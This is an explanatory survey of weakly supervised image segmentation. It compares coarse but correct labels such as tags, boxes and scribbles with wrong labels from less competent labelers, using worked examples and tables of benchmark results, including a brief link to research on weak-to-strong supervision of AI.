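# Coarse but correct labels and labels from a less competent labeler in weakly supervised segmentation

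## Coarse labels and wrong labels: the difference

Image segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image. In a photograph of a street, a segmentation model labels each pixel with a class such as road, car, person or sky. In a medical scan, a model might mark the pixels that belong to a tumor. *A Survey on Label-efficient Deep Image Segmentation* (Shen, Peng and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes semantic segmentation, where two adjacent cars form one region of the class "car", from instance segmentation, where each car gets its own region. An object detector returns only a class and a rectangle for each object, without identifying which pixels inside the rectangle belong to the object.

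Segmentation models learn from images paired with labels, which people or other models supply. The natural label is a mask, which assigns a class to every pixel. Training on correct masks is called full supervision, and training on anything worse is usually called weak supervision. Weak supervision includes both labels that are correct but coarse, such as "there is a dog in this image", and complete masks that put the object in the wrong place. Results for coarse labels may not hold for wrong labels.

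### Masks, tags, boxes and scribbles

A coarse label carries only part of the information in a mask. Three types come up most often:

- A tag lists a class that is present in the image. At least one pixel belongs to that class, and the tag leaves open which.
- A box is a rectangle around an object, together with the object's class. A tight box touches the object on all four sides, so if the object is in one piece, every row and every column of the box contains at least one of its pixels.
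- A scribble is a freehand stroke on an object or on the background. It fixes the class of the pixels under the stroke and of no others. A point is the smallest possible scribble.

People use coarse labels because full masks take a long time to draw. *What's the Point* (Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2015) calculates labeling times for PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard benchmark of photographs with 20 object classes. Tags take 20 seconds per image, at one second per class. Adding one point on each class present brings the total to 22.1 seconds, and adding one scribble per class instead brings it to 34.9. Full masks take 239.7 seconds, nearly all of it spent tracing an average of 2.8 objects at about 79 seconds each. *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) estimates that drawing a box takes 7 seconds per object. Street scenes take much longer to mask. *The Cityscapes Dataset for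 Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) reports an average of more than an hour and a half per image for fine masks, including quality control, and less than seven minutes for coarse ones.

Labeling medical images takes expertise as well as time, because accurate masks require a specialist's knowledge (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *EAUWSeg*). A hospital can save the specialist's time by asking for a box instead of an outline, or by asking someone less qualified to draw the outline. These two choices damage the training data in different ways.

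### Granularity and competence

Granularity is how much of the mask a label specifies, whether or not the label is true. Labeler competence is whether the labeler could give the right mask with enough time and care. Granularity belongs to the label; competence belongs to the person or model behind it, and it can differ from one image to the next. Labels can come out right or wrong at either granularity:

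| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | A stroke on a cat, marked "cat" | The tag "malamute" on a photo of a husky, from someone who cannot tell the breeds apart |
| Fine | A careful outline of the whole cat | A neat outline of healthy tissue next to a tumor, from someone who cannot see the tumor |

A labeler who did too little could have drawn the correct mask with more time, while a less competent labeler could not. The person who drew a stroke on the cat could have outlined the whole animal but was only asked for a stroke. The person who outlined healthy tissue chose the wrong region, so more time would only have made the outline neater.

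Cityscapes contains labels that are coarse but correct. *Semantic Segmentation with Scarce Data* (2018) reports that annotators drew the coarse polygons under a single rule, that each polygon contain pixels of only one class. Of the pixels they labeled, 97% have the same class in the fine masks. Yet when the paper compares the coarse polygons with the fine masks as if the polygons were complete, they reach a mean intersection over union (mIoU) of only 47.81%. This standard measure divides the overlap of the predicted and true regions by their union for each class, then averages over the classes. Most of the gap between 97% and 47.81% must come from unlabeled pixels.

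Real coarse labels contain errors too. Bearman and colleagues found that 7.2% of their workers' points and 6.3% of the pixels under scribbles fell on another class. Many of these errors are presumably slips of the hand, which the same worker could fix on a second look. But when workers had to click on every object instead of one per class, the share of points on the wrong class rose to 14.8%, which Bearman and colleagues attributed to blurry or very small objects. A worker couldn't fix the errors caused by blur just by looking longer. In many of these cases it isn't clear that the worker was wrong, because the reference masks omit the object. So "coarse but correct" is an idealization, though a fairly close one here.

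A less competent labeler can still give a correct label if it is coarse enough. For example, someone who cannot tell a husky from a malamute can truthfully write "dog". *Efficient Algorithms for Learning from Coarse Labels* (2021) builds its model of coarse data around this sort of case, with a dog expert who labels part of a collection of cat and dog pictures. Similarly, the annotators for *ScribbleSup* (2016) drew scribbles where they felt confident and could skip object boundaries and ambiguous regions, while a second annotator checked that every object had a scribble. False labels tend to appear when someone has to give more detail than they know. This happens with full masks, because annotators must label every pixel. Coarseness and correctness are therefore different properties, but they are linked in practice because more people can answer correctly when asked for less detail.

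### A label as a set of masks

A label is compatible with every mask of the image that it doesn't rule out. Let S be the set of these compatible masks. S is enormous for a tag and has one member for a full mask. The smaller S is, the finer the label's granularity, and the label is correct if S contains the true mask. A label is underspecified when S contains the true mask and others, because they all fit the label equally well.

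Partial-label learning uses the same device in ordinary classification, giving each example a set of candidate classes instead of a single class. *Learning with Proper Partial Labels* (2021) states that the field's key assumption is that the candidate set always includes the true class. A labeler who cannot judge the answer breaks this assumption.

A model can train on S directly. For a given image, the model spreads its probability over all possible masks. Add up the probability of those in S, and the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

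loss = −log P(mask in S | image).

*Weakly Supervised Segmentation as Semantic-Based Regularization* (Colamonaco, Florea and Maene, 2026) uses this loss and writes each type of label as a logical formula that a mask either satisfies or violates. When S has one member and the model treats pixels as independent given the image, the loss becomes the pixel-by-pixel cross-entropy used in full supervision.

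A very small example makes the difference between the two axes concrete. Take an image of nine pixels, three by three, where each pixel is either object (X) or background (.). There are 2⁹ = 512 possible masks. The true object is a plus of five pixels, shown on the left. On the right is the mask that a less competent labeler draws, who sees only the middle row:

```
true mask      labeler's mask
  . X .            . . .
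  X X X            X X X
  . X .            . . .
```

The table gives four possible labels for this image. The last column is the loss, computed with natural logarithms, for an untrained model that gives every pixel a 50% chance of being object.

| Label | Compatible masks | True plus among them? | Loss before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: "object present" | 511 | yes | 0.002 |
| Tight box around the whole grid | 265 | yes | 0.66 |
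| Scribble: center is object, one corner is background | 128 | yes | 1.39 |
| Full mask: middle row only | 1 | no | 6.24 |

The tag rules out only the empty mask. The tight box requires an object pixel in every row and every column. Of the 7³ = 343 masks with no empty row, 3³ = 27 leave a given column empty. Adding these up over the three columns gives 81, but this counts the 3 masks with two empty columns twice, so 343 − 81 + 3 = 265 masks remain. The scribble fixes two pixels and leaves seven free, so it allows 2⁷ = 128 masks.

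The most specific label in the table is the only wrong one. It also has the strongest influence on the model at the start of training, which is why people pay for correct masks.

The wrong mask scores reasonably well by the usual measures. It agrees with the plus on seven of nine pixels. Its intersection over union is 3/5 for the object and 4/6 for the background, so its mIoU is 63%. Its Dice score, which is twice the overlap of two regions divided by the sum of their sizes, is 0.75 for the object. If the scribble is read as a full mask, with every unmarked pixel as background, its mIoU is only 35%. The false label therefore scores far above the true one, and a trainer who knows only the score cannot tell whether a label falls short because it is coarse or because it is wrong.

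A model that already puts all its probability on the plus has zero loss under the tag, the box or the scribble, so training doesn't change it. Under the wrong mask, the same model has infinite loss. Even a model that puts 99% of its probability on the plus has a loss of at least 4.6 under the wrong mask, and it can lower that loss only by moving probability to the middle row.

Coarse labels have a weakness too, because a wrong mask can also fit them. A model that is certain the object is only the center pixel has zero loss under both the tag and the scribble, though it misses four fifths of the plus. Bearman and colleagues describe this as a common failure in practice, with weakly supervised models settling on a small part of the object. Selecting the true mask from those that fit the label requires additional information, such as the assumption that neighboring pixels of similar color belong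 together.

Elementary probability puts both points in one place. If the true mask lies in S, then

P(true mask) = P(S) × P(true mask | S),

and if it lies outside S, then

P(true mask) = (1 − P(S)) × P(true mask | not S).

Training raises P(S), which raises the probability of the true mask if the label is correct and the second factor holds steady. If the label is wrong, training drives that probability toward zero, whatever the second factor does. Colamonaco and colleagues derive an equivalent identity and treat the second factor as a constant for correct labels. That seems generous, because a coarse label doesn't determine what share of S goes to the true mask.

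Combining correct labels can also narrow the set of possible masks without excluding the true one. For example, 61 masks satisfy both the box and the scribble, and the plus is one of them. More correct labels can shrink this set further. The wrong mask conflicts with the box because its top and bottom rows are empty, so no mask satisfies both. A trainer who has both labels therefore knows that one of them is false, but would have no such warning with only the wrong mask.

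More data can make up for low granularity. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning from Coarse Labels* proves that if a learner can work from fine labels using only averages over the data, it can also work from coarse labels with polynomially more examples, provided the coarse labels preserve enough information about the fine ones. The proof assumes that each coarse label is a set containing the true fine label, so the result does not cover wrong labels.

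The contents of S depend partly on how the trainer reads the label. Wang and colleagues ask annotators for two polygons per lesion, one roughly inscribed in it and one roughly enclosing it. Either polygon would be wrong as a full mask, because the inner one cuts off the lesion's edge and the outer one includes healthy tissue. The two are correct when read as bounds: pixels inside the inner polygon are lesion, pixels outside the outer one are background, and pixels between them are left unlabeled. A trainer can make a correct coarse label wrong by filling in what the labeler left blank, for example by treating every pixel in a box as object. Turning a misplaced outline into a correct coarse label is harder, because the trainer would have to widen it by a margin large enough to include the true boundary, and would need to know how far off the labeler was.

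### Incomplete, inexact and inaccurate supervision

The most widely used classification of weak supervision, from Zhou's (2018) *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning*, has three types and no separate category for labeler competence. Supervision is incomplete when only some training examples have labels, inexact when the labels are coarse, and inaccurate when the labels are sometimes wrong. Zhou adds that the types often occur together.

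Shen and colleagues apply Zhou's terms to segmentation. They class tags, boxes and scribbles as inexact, and full masks with some wrong pixels as inaccurate. Their scheme has no category for a label that is both coarse and false, such as the wrong breed tag. Their table of representative methods has more than a dozen entries under inexact supervision and one under inaccurate, which suggests that most of the research has gone into inexact supervision. The terms are also used inconsistently across papers. Colamonaco and colleagues call a constraint "inexact" when the true mask may violate it, which in Zhou's terms is inaccurate.

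Labels from a less competent labeler fall mainly under Zhou's inaccurate type, which also covers wrong labels with other causes. Zhou's causes include careless or weary annotators, paid online workers who answer almost at random, people who give wrong answers on purpose, and tasks that are too difficult for many workers. Only the last is a lack of competence, because more time would help a weary annotator label correctly but not a worker whose task is too difficult.

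The remedies that Zhou surveys work better for careless labelers than for incapable ones. Two of them are to take the majority of several labels per example, and to remove or relabel examples whose labels differ from those of similar examples. Both work when errors are scattered, and most of the theory Zhou cites assumes random errors, which tend to average out. If most workers misread the same kind of image in the same way, the majority is wrong and similar examples have the same mistake. Active learning, in which the learner picks examples and asks for their labels, avoids the problem by assuming an expert who can supply the truth. A more promising idea in Zhou's survey is to give workers an "unsure" option. In terms of compatible masks, this lets a worker return a large S that contains the truth instead of a small one that may not.

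Some inexact labels also come from incompetent labelers, in the sense that even the experts don't know the finer answer. Zhou's main example of inexact supervision is drug discovery. A molecule can take many shapes, and it works as a drug if one of them has the right properties. Among known molecules, experts know which ones work but not which shape is responsible. They would fail the test, but their labels are still correct, and the labels are safe to learn from because nobody required the experts to name a shape.

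The difference between coarse and wrong labels also matters to people who ask how humans could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, who also use the term weak supervision. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, starts from the observation that developers now train language models largely on human ratings of the models' behavior, which works well when the raters can tell good behavior from bad. It would break down if, for example, a model wrote a million lines of complicated code, which humans could not reliably judge for safety. The paper calls this problem a special type of weakly supervised learning. Its labels come from weaker models, and it attributes the errors in them to those models' lack of capability, which places the problem on the competence axis. Human reviewers might still give correct coarse labels in some cases,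 for instance by recording that a program crashed, but they may misjudge whether the code is safe however long they look. Segmentation models trained on boxes come close to full supervision, but the people who drew the boxes knew where the objects were. That result is encouraging for supervising more capable systems only if it owed something to the student (the model trained on the labels) as well as to the truth of the labels. Burns and colleagues hope the student can contribute in their setting, because a capable model may already have a good internal grasp of the task that even flawed labels can bring out.

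## Image-level tags

A tag doesn't give the object's location, so a segmentation model trained only on tags has to learn it by comparing photographs with and without the tag.

### From tags to masks

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation via Cross-architecture Consistency Regularization* (Zhang and Hsu, 2025) describes the standard method in three steps. First, developers train a classifier, which only predicts which classes an image contains, and use it to compute a rough heat map for each class. Next, they refine the heat maps into pseudo-masks, which are model-generated masks used as training labels. Finally, they train an ordinary segmentation model, the student, on the pseudo-masks as if a person had drawn them.

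Researchers call the heat map a class activation map. The classifier's last layers turn the image into a stack of coarse grids, or feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern such as fur or wheels. Write f_k(x, y) for the value of feature map k at position (x, y). The classifier averages each feature map over its N positions, then adds up the averages, using a weight w_k^c for how strongly pattern k counts as evidence for class c. Taking the same weighted sum position by position gives the class activation map M_c, and the average of M_c is the classifier's score for the class (leaving out a constant):

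```
M_c(x, y) = Σ_k  w_k^c · f_k(x, y)

score_c   = (1/N) · Σ_(x,y)  M_c(x, y)
```

Training compares the score with the tag, so only the map's average affects the loss. Suppose a dog covers 40 of an image's 100 positions and its head covers 8. A map with the value 1 on the whole dog and 0 elsewhere averages 0.4, and so does a map with the value 5 on the head and 0 elsewhere. Both maps give the same loss, but a mask made from the second has an intersection over union of 20% with the dog.

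To get a pseudo-mask, developers keep the positions where the map exceeds a cut-off. They then fit the resulting mask to the image, for example by moving the mask's edges to where the color changes. Zhang and Hsu found that the best cut-off varied significantly between images, although pipelines commonly use a fixed one.

Learning from tags is a case of multiple-instance learning, where each label applies to a bag of instances and a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is. Here the image is the bag and its pixels are the instances, like the molecule and its shapes in Zhou's drug example. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation Based on Web Image Co-segmentation* (2017) credits Pinheiro and a co-author with an early segmentation model of this kind. They claimed that training on tags teaches a model to pick out the right pixels, and that extra smoothness assumptions then give good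 masks.

Object detectors can learn from tags in the same way. The historical example is the weakly supervised deep detection network (WSDDN), which Hakan Bilen and Andrea Vedaldi published in 2016. A separate algorithm first proposes a large number of candidate boxes for each image. One branch of the network then looks at each box r and divides a total of 1 among the classes, which gives A(c | r). A second branch looks at each class c and divides a total of 1 among the boxes, which gives B(r | c). The network multiplies the two numbers and adds up the products over all boxes:

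```
p_c = Σ_r  A(c | r) · B(r | c)
```

Training pushes p_c toward 1 if the image has the tag c and toward 0 if it doesn't. The network can only get a high p_c by putting weight on boxes whose contents look like the class, and those boxes become the detections. WSDDN has the same weakness as the class activation map, because a box around the dog's head can bring p_c to 1 as well as a box around the whole dog can.

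### How a true tag leaves the mask open

Real pseudo-masks often have these gaps. In *Adaptive Early-Learning Correction for Segmentation from Noisy Annotations*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) show pseudo-masks for PASCAL VOC images that leave out the bodies of dogs, cats and people, and the upper half of a bus. They suggest that these parts do little to distinguish one class from another.

Maps can also cover too much, including whatever always appears with the object. Zhang and Hsu found this with industrial smoke, which always appears with chimneys. Their classifier recognized smoke with high accuracy, but its maps highlighted the surroundings. Refinement makes such errors worse, presumably because it fits a map that highlights a chimney to the chimney's sharp edges. *Weakly Supervised Object Segmentation by Background Conditional Divergence* (2025) shows learned masks of ships in sonar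 images that also cover the ships' shadows.

Partial-label learning, with its sets of candidate classes that include the true one, has a condition for when more data can correct errors like these. Cour, Sapp and Taskar gave it in *Learning from Partial Labels* (2011), and Liu and Dietterich developed it in *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem* (2014). For a given kind of example and a given wrong class, there is some probability that the wrong class is also among the candidates. Let γ be the highest such probability. When a model predicts a wrong class, the prediction then falls outside the candidate set at least 1 − γ of the time, which exposes the error. It follows that

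true error rate ≤ (share of predictions outside the candidate set) / (1 − γ).

If γ is 0.9 and 1% of predictions fall outside their candidate sets, the true error rate is at most 10%. If γ is 1, some wrong class always appears alongside the right one, so a model can keep predicting that wrong class without contradicting a label. Liu and Dietterich prove that if γ is below 1, a learner that finds a rule consistent with all the candidate sets will be approximately correct given enough examples. Their bound on the number of examples grows as γ approaches 1.

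This applies to tags if we treat each pixel as an example whose candidates are the image's tags plus "background". The correct class for a pixel of rail is background. If rails appear only in photographs tagged "train", "train" is a candidate for every rail pixel, and γ is 1. The dog's body is a harder case. Background is a candidate for every pixel of every photograph, so candidate sets alone can never show that a model is wrong to label the body as background. The tag also requires at least one pixel to be labeled dog, but in most photographs labeling the head is enough.

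A small example shows which photographs would help. Suppose the training set contains only photographs of trains on rails, tagged "train", and photographs of scenes with neither trains nor rails. In each train photograph, the train covers 30 of 100 pixels, 10 of them its front end, and the rails cover another 20. The table compares four rules for which pixels to mark as train. An image counts as containing a train if the rule marks any pixel in it, so all four rules predict every tag correctly in the original set. The last two columns show whether each rule still predicts every tag correctly after adding one new kind of photograph.

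| Pixels marked "train" | Overlap with the true train (IoU) | Add trains with hidden rails | Add empty tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole train | 100% | fits | fits |
| Front end only | 33% | fits | fits |
| Train and rails | 60% | fits | ruled out |
| Rails only | 0% | ruled out | ruled out |

Photographs of empty track are the more useful addition, since they also rule out a mask that covers both train and rails. They work because the tags are complete, so a missing "train" tag correctly indicates that the photograph contains no train. Neither addition rules out a mask that covers only the front end of the train. Ruling that out would take photographs of carriages alone, tagged "train".

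For class activation maps, we can calculate which of these masks the original photographs produce. Suppose the classifier has one feature map for trains and one for rails, each with the value 1 on its own pixels and 0 elsewhere. In every train photograph, the train map averages 0.3 and the rail map averages 0.2. Both average 0 in all other photographs. If both weights start at zero, every training step changes them in the ratio 3 to 2, so the final activation map is two thirds as strong on the rails as on the train. A cut-off at half the maximum keeps both, which gives the pseudo-mask in the third row of the table. If the training set includes photographs of empty tracks, the rail weight becomes negligible relative to the train weight after enough training.

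*Separate and Conquer* (2024) measured this kind of confusion on the VOC validation set, using classes with a typical companion, such as boats with water and trains with railroad. For each class, it divided the number of pixels wrongly marked as that class by the number marked correctly. Its own method cuts training images into patches, so that an object and its companion can end up in different patches. Compared with ToCo, an earlier tag-trained method, it reports a ratio 79% lower for boats and 21% lower for trains. Over all classes the ratio was 0.23, which it reports as at least 9% below its competitors. The ratio counts every wrong pixel, whether rail or sky, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from less confusion with companions. The patches also need their own tags, which the method takes from class activation maps, so a patch of bare rails could be tagged "train".

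*Railroad is not a Train* (2021) measures the problem more cleanly by using PASCAL-Context, a dataset with masks for the whole scene, including the water, railroads and platforms. The paper found that SEAM, a method that tries to spread the map over the full extent of the object, easily mislabeled pixels that accompany the object as part of it. Fixing one failure can thus worsen the other, since a method that extends the map from the locomotive to the carriages may extend it to the rails too.

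Two further experiments changed the data instead of the method. *Weakly Supervised Point Cloud Segmentation via Conservative Propagation of Scene-level Labels* (2023) used S3DIS, a set of 3D scans of indoor spaces. Every scene contains a floor, a ceiling and walls, so a model can swap these classes without changing the loss. The researchers removed the floor from one randomly chosen scene and the ceiling from another. Any swap of the three classes then contradicted the labels of at least one scene, and both segmentation methods they tested improved notably. The edit moved γ in the learnability condition from 1 to just below 1. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation in Different Image Domains* (2019) discarded the half of a satellite image training set with the most classes per image. The model retrained on the remaining half separated forest from farmland better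 and recognized a river it had missed before.

### How accurate tag-trained models are

Colamonaco and colleagues (May 2026) list two tag-trained models that use Mask2Former, a standard segmentation architecture. These models score 82.6 and 82.3 mIoU on the VOC validation set, compared with 86.0 for Mask2Former with full supervision. *ModuSeg* (He, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) reports a higher score of 86.3, and *TAG* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) reports 89.5.

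Most of these methods depend on large pretrained models. The two most common are CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects in response to a prompt such as a click or a box. Yang and Gong's 82.6 model uses both. S2C (2024) uses SAM. *DiCLIP* (2026) combines CLIP with the image generator Stable Diffusion. ModuSeg gets its pseudo-masks from CorrCLIP, a segmentation method built on CLIP, and uses two other pretrained models to find and compare regions. TAG adapts SAM3, a recent version of SAM that accepts class names as prompts. He et al. list *Separate and Conquer* as using only tags, without CLIP or SAM.

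| Method | Training labels from VOC | Uses CLIP or SAM | VOC validation mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Separate and Conquer* | tags | neither | 74.0 |
| S2C | tags | SAM | 78.2 |
| *DiCLIP* | tags | CLIP | 78.8 |
| Yang and Gong | tags | CLIP and SAM | 82.6 |
| SAM3 without further training | none | SAM3 | 83.5 |
| Mask2Former, full supervision | masks | – | 86.0 |
| ModuSeg | tags | CLIP | 86.3 |
| TAG | tags | SAM3 | 89.5 |

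Without any VOC tags, SAM3 scores higher than Yang and Gong's model, and the tags add six points. TAG's score is well above the 86.0 for full supervision, but this doesn't show that tags are better than masks, because SAM3 is a different model with far more pretraining, including on correct masks.

He et al. made a fairer comparison within one system, ModuSeg, which classifies a region by looking up similar regions in a bank of examples taken from the pseudo-masks. When they built the bank from correct masks instead, the VOC score rose only from 86.3 to 86.7. On COCO, a larger and harder benchmark with 80 object classes, it rose from 56.7 to 62.5. For this system, tags are nearly as good as masks on VOC but clearly worse on COCO.

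According to Zhu and colleagues, such a coarse label can be enough because SAM3 usually outlines objects well but gets the class wrong. In one image, its outline of a cushion had an intersection over union of 93.2% with the correct one, but the model labeled it "pillow". Keeping SAM3's outlines and correcting only the classes raised its mIoU by 47.2 points on ADE20K, a benchmark of varied scenes. Giving it perfect outlines and keeping its own classes lowered the score. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) describes the same kind of error in segmentation models whose training data ties a class to its surroundings, and notes that overlap measures such as mIoU can hide the difference between a bad outline and a wrong class. Tags help SAM3 by correcting the class, but an older pipeline with no good outlines to start from needs much more than that.

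### Students that outperform their pseudo-masks

One objection to counting these results as success with coarse but correct labels is that the student in the standard pipeline trains on pseudo-masks rather than on the tags themselves. The pseudo-masks are dense and often wrong, and the student can still end up more accurate than they are. If so, researchers have already been training on the output of an unreliable labeler, and the distinction between coarse and wrong labels matters less than it seemed to.

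Testing this requires scoring the pseudo-masks and the student on the same images, but many papers score pseudo-masks on training images and students on new ones. *DatUS^2* (2024) reports both scores on the training images of SUIM, an underwater dataset. The student trained on the pseudo-masks scored slightly higher than they did on mIoU (24.19 versus 23.19) but labeled slightly fewer pixels correctly (61.43% versus 61.56%). The pseudo-masks were made without any labels, not even tags.

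Liu and colleagues give the objection better support. They tracked the student's predictions on the pixels that its training masks had mislabeled. Early in training, these predictions moved toward the correct labels. In VOC photographs, the student filled in bodies of dogs and cats that the pseudo-masks had left out. With more training, it memorized the errors, and the bodies disappeared again. Their method detects when the student's fit to its labels starts to level off, separately for each class, and from then on replaces labels with the student's own confident predictions. With SEAM's pseudo-masks, the final VOC score rose from 64.5 to 69.3. About 2.6 points of the gain came from correcting the labels, and the rest from training on each image at several sizes. *Pseudo-mask Matters in Weakly-supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2021) uses a simpler version of the idea, in which the student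 finishes training and then relabels the images for another round.

The student presumably learns about the dog's body from other photographs. If the pseudo-masks include the body in some images and omit it in others, labeling all of it as dog is a simpler rule than reproducing each omission. This fails when the error is the same every time. Liu and colleagues report that their correction did not help with bicycles, where the initial masks filled in the gaps in the frame, or with a chair mislabeled as a sofa. Rails under trains would probably cause the same problem.

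Other comparisons are harder to interpret. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation via Progressive Patch Learning* (2022) reports COCO scores of 29.1 for the class activation maps, 35.2 for the refined pseudo-masks and 33.4 for the student, so the student scored below its labels. This comparison may be unfair to the student, since pseudo-masks usually benefit from the images' tags, while a student has to recognize the classes in new images by itself. He and colleagues report a much larger gain, with both scores measured on the VOC validation set. CorrCLIP alone scores 74.8, and ModuSeg, which is built on CorrCLIP's pseudo-masks, scores 86.3. But ModuSeg also uses two other pretrained models and filters those pseudo-masks with the tags.

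One reply to the objection relies on that filter. A correct list of tags rules out every class not on it, and the pseudo-masks carry this information even if the student never sees the tags. He and colleagues apply the filter by setting CorrCLIP's score for each untagged class to minus infinity, so that no pixel can receive that class. This raised the accuracy of the pseudo-masks from 68.7 to 78.8 mIoU on the VOC training images and from 42.5 to 54.6 on COCO. The pseudo-masks are still often wrong, but only about where the classes in the image are, whereas a labeler who cannot tell which classes are present may also add absent ones.

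Another reply is that the developers can recognize a bad pseudo-mask, since anyone can see that rails are not part of a train. They also have correct masks for validation images, which they can use to compare methods and choose settings. Developers need to tell the two common failures apart because they need opposite fixes. A map that covers only the dog's head has to grow, while one that covers the rails has to shrink. Someone who couldn't tell a train from its rails would not know which fix to apply, and the classifier's accuracy on the tags would look equally good in both cases.

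I think these replies account for most of the success, so tag-trained segmentation is weak evidence about labelers who cannot judge the answer.

The tag filter added about 10 points on VOC, while the gains clearly due to the student were between 1 and 3 points, though these numbers come from different systems and datasets. The objection still has some merit, because Liu and colleagues' student filled in the missing bodies even though neither the tags nor a developer had identified them.

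Zhu and colleagues trained SAM3 on image tags from Qwen3.8, a language model that also accepts images, instead of human tags. Qwen listed the classes in each training image. They scored the results on ADE20K in panoptic quality, which combines finding, classifying and outlining objects. SAM3 scored about 32.7 before this training and 46.9 after training on human tags. It reached 37.5 when all of Qwen's tags were treated as correct, and 40.8 when low-confidence tags were given less weight. Both kinds of tag have the same granularity, so the difference of 6 to 9 points comes from Qwen's mistakes. Even the flawed tags improved SAM3, but Qwen is probably better than SAM3 at recognizing which classes are present, so the experiment doesn't show a model learning from a less competent labeler.

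## Bounding boxes and pretrained segmentation models

Unlike a tag, a box gives the object's location, though not its shape. If every object in an image has a tight box, then all pixels outside the boxes are background. Colamonaco and colleagues write the condition on the inside of a tight box as a logical formula, which in words is:

```
for every row of the box:     pixel 1 or pixel 2 or ... or the last pixel is object
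and
for every column of the box:  pixel 1 or pixel 2 or ... or the last pixel is object
```

Very different masks satisfy this formula. In a box of 100 by 100 pixels, a diagonal line of 100 object pixels satisfies it, and so does a completely filled box. The formula can also be false for a correct box. If a lamppost hides the middle of a car, the columns behind the post contain no visible car. A model that learns from boxes therefore needs further assumptions about what objects look like.

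### Box-trained models before SAM

One such assumption is that objects tend to end at visible edges in the image. *BoxSup* (Dai, He and Sun, 2015) uses an existing algorithm to find candidate regions in each image. For each box, it picks a candidate that fits the box closely and agrees with the model's current predictions. It alternates between picking candidates and training the model on them as if they were correct masks. On the VOC validation set, this reached 62.0 mIoU, compared with 63.8 for the same model with full supervision. Labeling every pixel in a box as object, which adds false labels in the corners, reached only 52.3.

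Dai and colleagues also added 123,287 COCO images to the VOC images with masks. The score rose from 63.8 to 68.2 when the new images had boxes and to 68.1 when they had masks. Most of the improvement from the added boxes was in the middle of objects rather than at their edges. The extra boxes mainly helped the model recognize classes, while it could still learn outlines from the VOC masks.

Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *BoxInst*, trained on boxes without making masks first. Their loss has two terms:

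- The projection term takes the model's highest object probability in each row and column. It pushes this value toward 1 for rows and columns that cross the box and toward 0 for the others.
- The color term pushes nearby pixels of similar color toward the same label.

*BoxInst* reports instance segmentation results in mask average precision (AP), which is high when a model finds each object and outlines it closely. On COCO validation images, using filled boxes as masks gave 10.6 AP. The projection term alone gave 21.2, both terms gave 30.7, and full supervision gave 35.4. In the main comparison, which used a larger model and COCO's test images, BoxInst scored 33.2 AP and full supervision scored 39.1. *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* describes this result, 85% of full supervision, as still far behind. Later box-trained methods such as *Box2Mask* (2022) score higher than BoxInst.

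At the chosen color threshold, 98.3% of the pixel pairs that the color term treats as having the same label really do. Tian and colleagues also tried treating all nearby pairs as having the same label, whatever their colors. This was still right for 94.1% of pairs, but AP fell from 30.7 to 9.4 because the model labeled almost the whole box as object. A small share of errors can do this much damage when they always occur in the same kind of place, and here they included every pair that crossed the edge of an object.

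Even with a good threshold, BoxInst sometimes outlines the wrong region. Tian and colleagues attribute this to incorrect masks that are still compatible with both loss terms.

### Labels as logical formulas

BoxInst had to learn to outline objects from boxes alone. Colamonaco and colleagues start from SAM, which can already outline objects, and adjust it to fit the labels. Their loss, as described earlier, is −log P, where P is the probability that the model's mask satisfies the label's formula. Computing P exactly is usually too slow, so they treat the parts of a formula as independent:

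```
P(A and B) ≈ P(A) · P(B)
P(A or B)  ≈ 1 − (1 − P(A)) · (1 − P(B))
```

In the earlier nine-pixel example, where each pixel has a 50% chance of being object, each row and each column contains an object pixel with probability 7/8. Multiplying these six probabilities gives about 0.45, for a loss of 0.80, while the exact loss is 0.66. The approximation is reasonable here, but the condition is very easy to satisfy in large boxes. If every pixel in a 100 by 100 box has a 10% chance of being object, P is about 99.5%. The loss is then almost zero, even though a mask made from the pixels above 50% would be empty.

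The method adds three assumptions that require no labels. Each pixel should share its class with at least one neighbor, and if all its neighbors have the same class, it should have that class too. Adjacent pixels in the same superpixel, a small patch of similar-looking pixels, should share a class.

Training has two stages. The first prompts SAM with the boxes and adjusts only its mask decoder, which produces the final mask, so that the output fits the formulas better. In the second, the adjusted SAM makes pseudo-masks, and a student model such as Mask2Former trains on them in the ordinary way. The student needs no boxes when it segments new images.

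The table shows the results on VOC, in mIoU.

| Source of the student's masks | Pseudo-masks, training images | Mask2Former student, validation images |
|---|---|---|
| SAM as released, boxes | 91.5 | – |
| SAM as released, boxes and scribbles | 91.8 | 85.2 |
| Adjusted SAM, boxes | 91.7 | 86.2 |
| Adjusted SAM, scribbles | 93.4 | 85.9 |
| Adjusted SAM, boxes and scribbles | 94.5 | 88.6 |
| Correct masks (full supervision) | 100 | 86.0 |

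With boxes alone, the formulas raised the accuracy of the pseudo-masks by only 0.2 points, so nearly all of that accuracy came from SAM. When scribbles were available too, the formulas raised it from 91.8 to 94.5, whereas adjusting SAM with the ordinary cross-entropy loss lowered it to 88.4.

Colamonaco and colleagues also removed one formula at a time from the full set. Removing the superpixel formula lowered the score by 3.5 points and removing the scribbles lowered it by 2.8, but removing the row-and-column formula lowered it by only 0.7. They explain that the prompt and the rule about pixels outside the boxes already supply most of the information in a box. The row-and-column formula also had little effect on the masks, as the share of masks that satisfied it on validation images rose only from 19.2% to 20.9%.

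### Scores above full supervision

The student trained on boxes and scribbles scores 2.6 points higher than the one trained on correct masks. With boxes alone, the lead is 0.2 points, less than the variation between training runs. The lead also depends on the student model. With DeepLabV2, an older architecture, full supervision scores higher on the VOC test set, 79.7 to 78.5.

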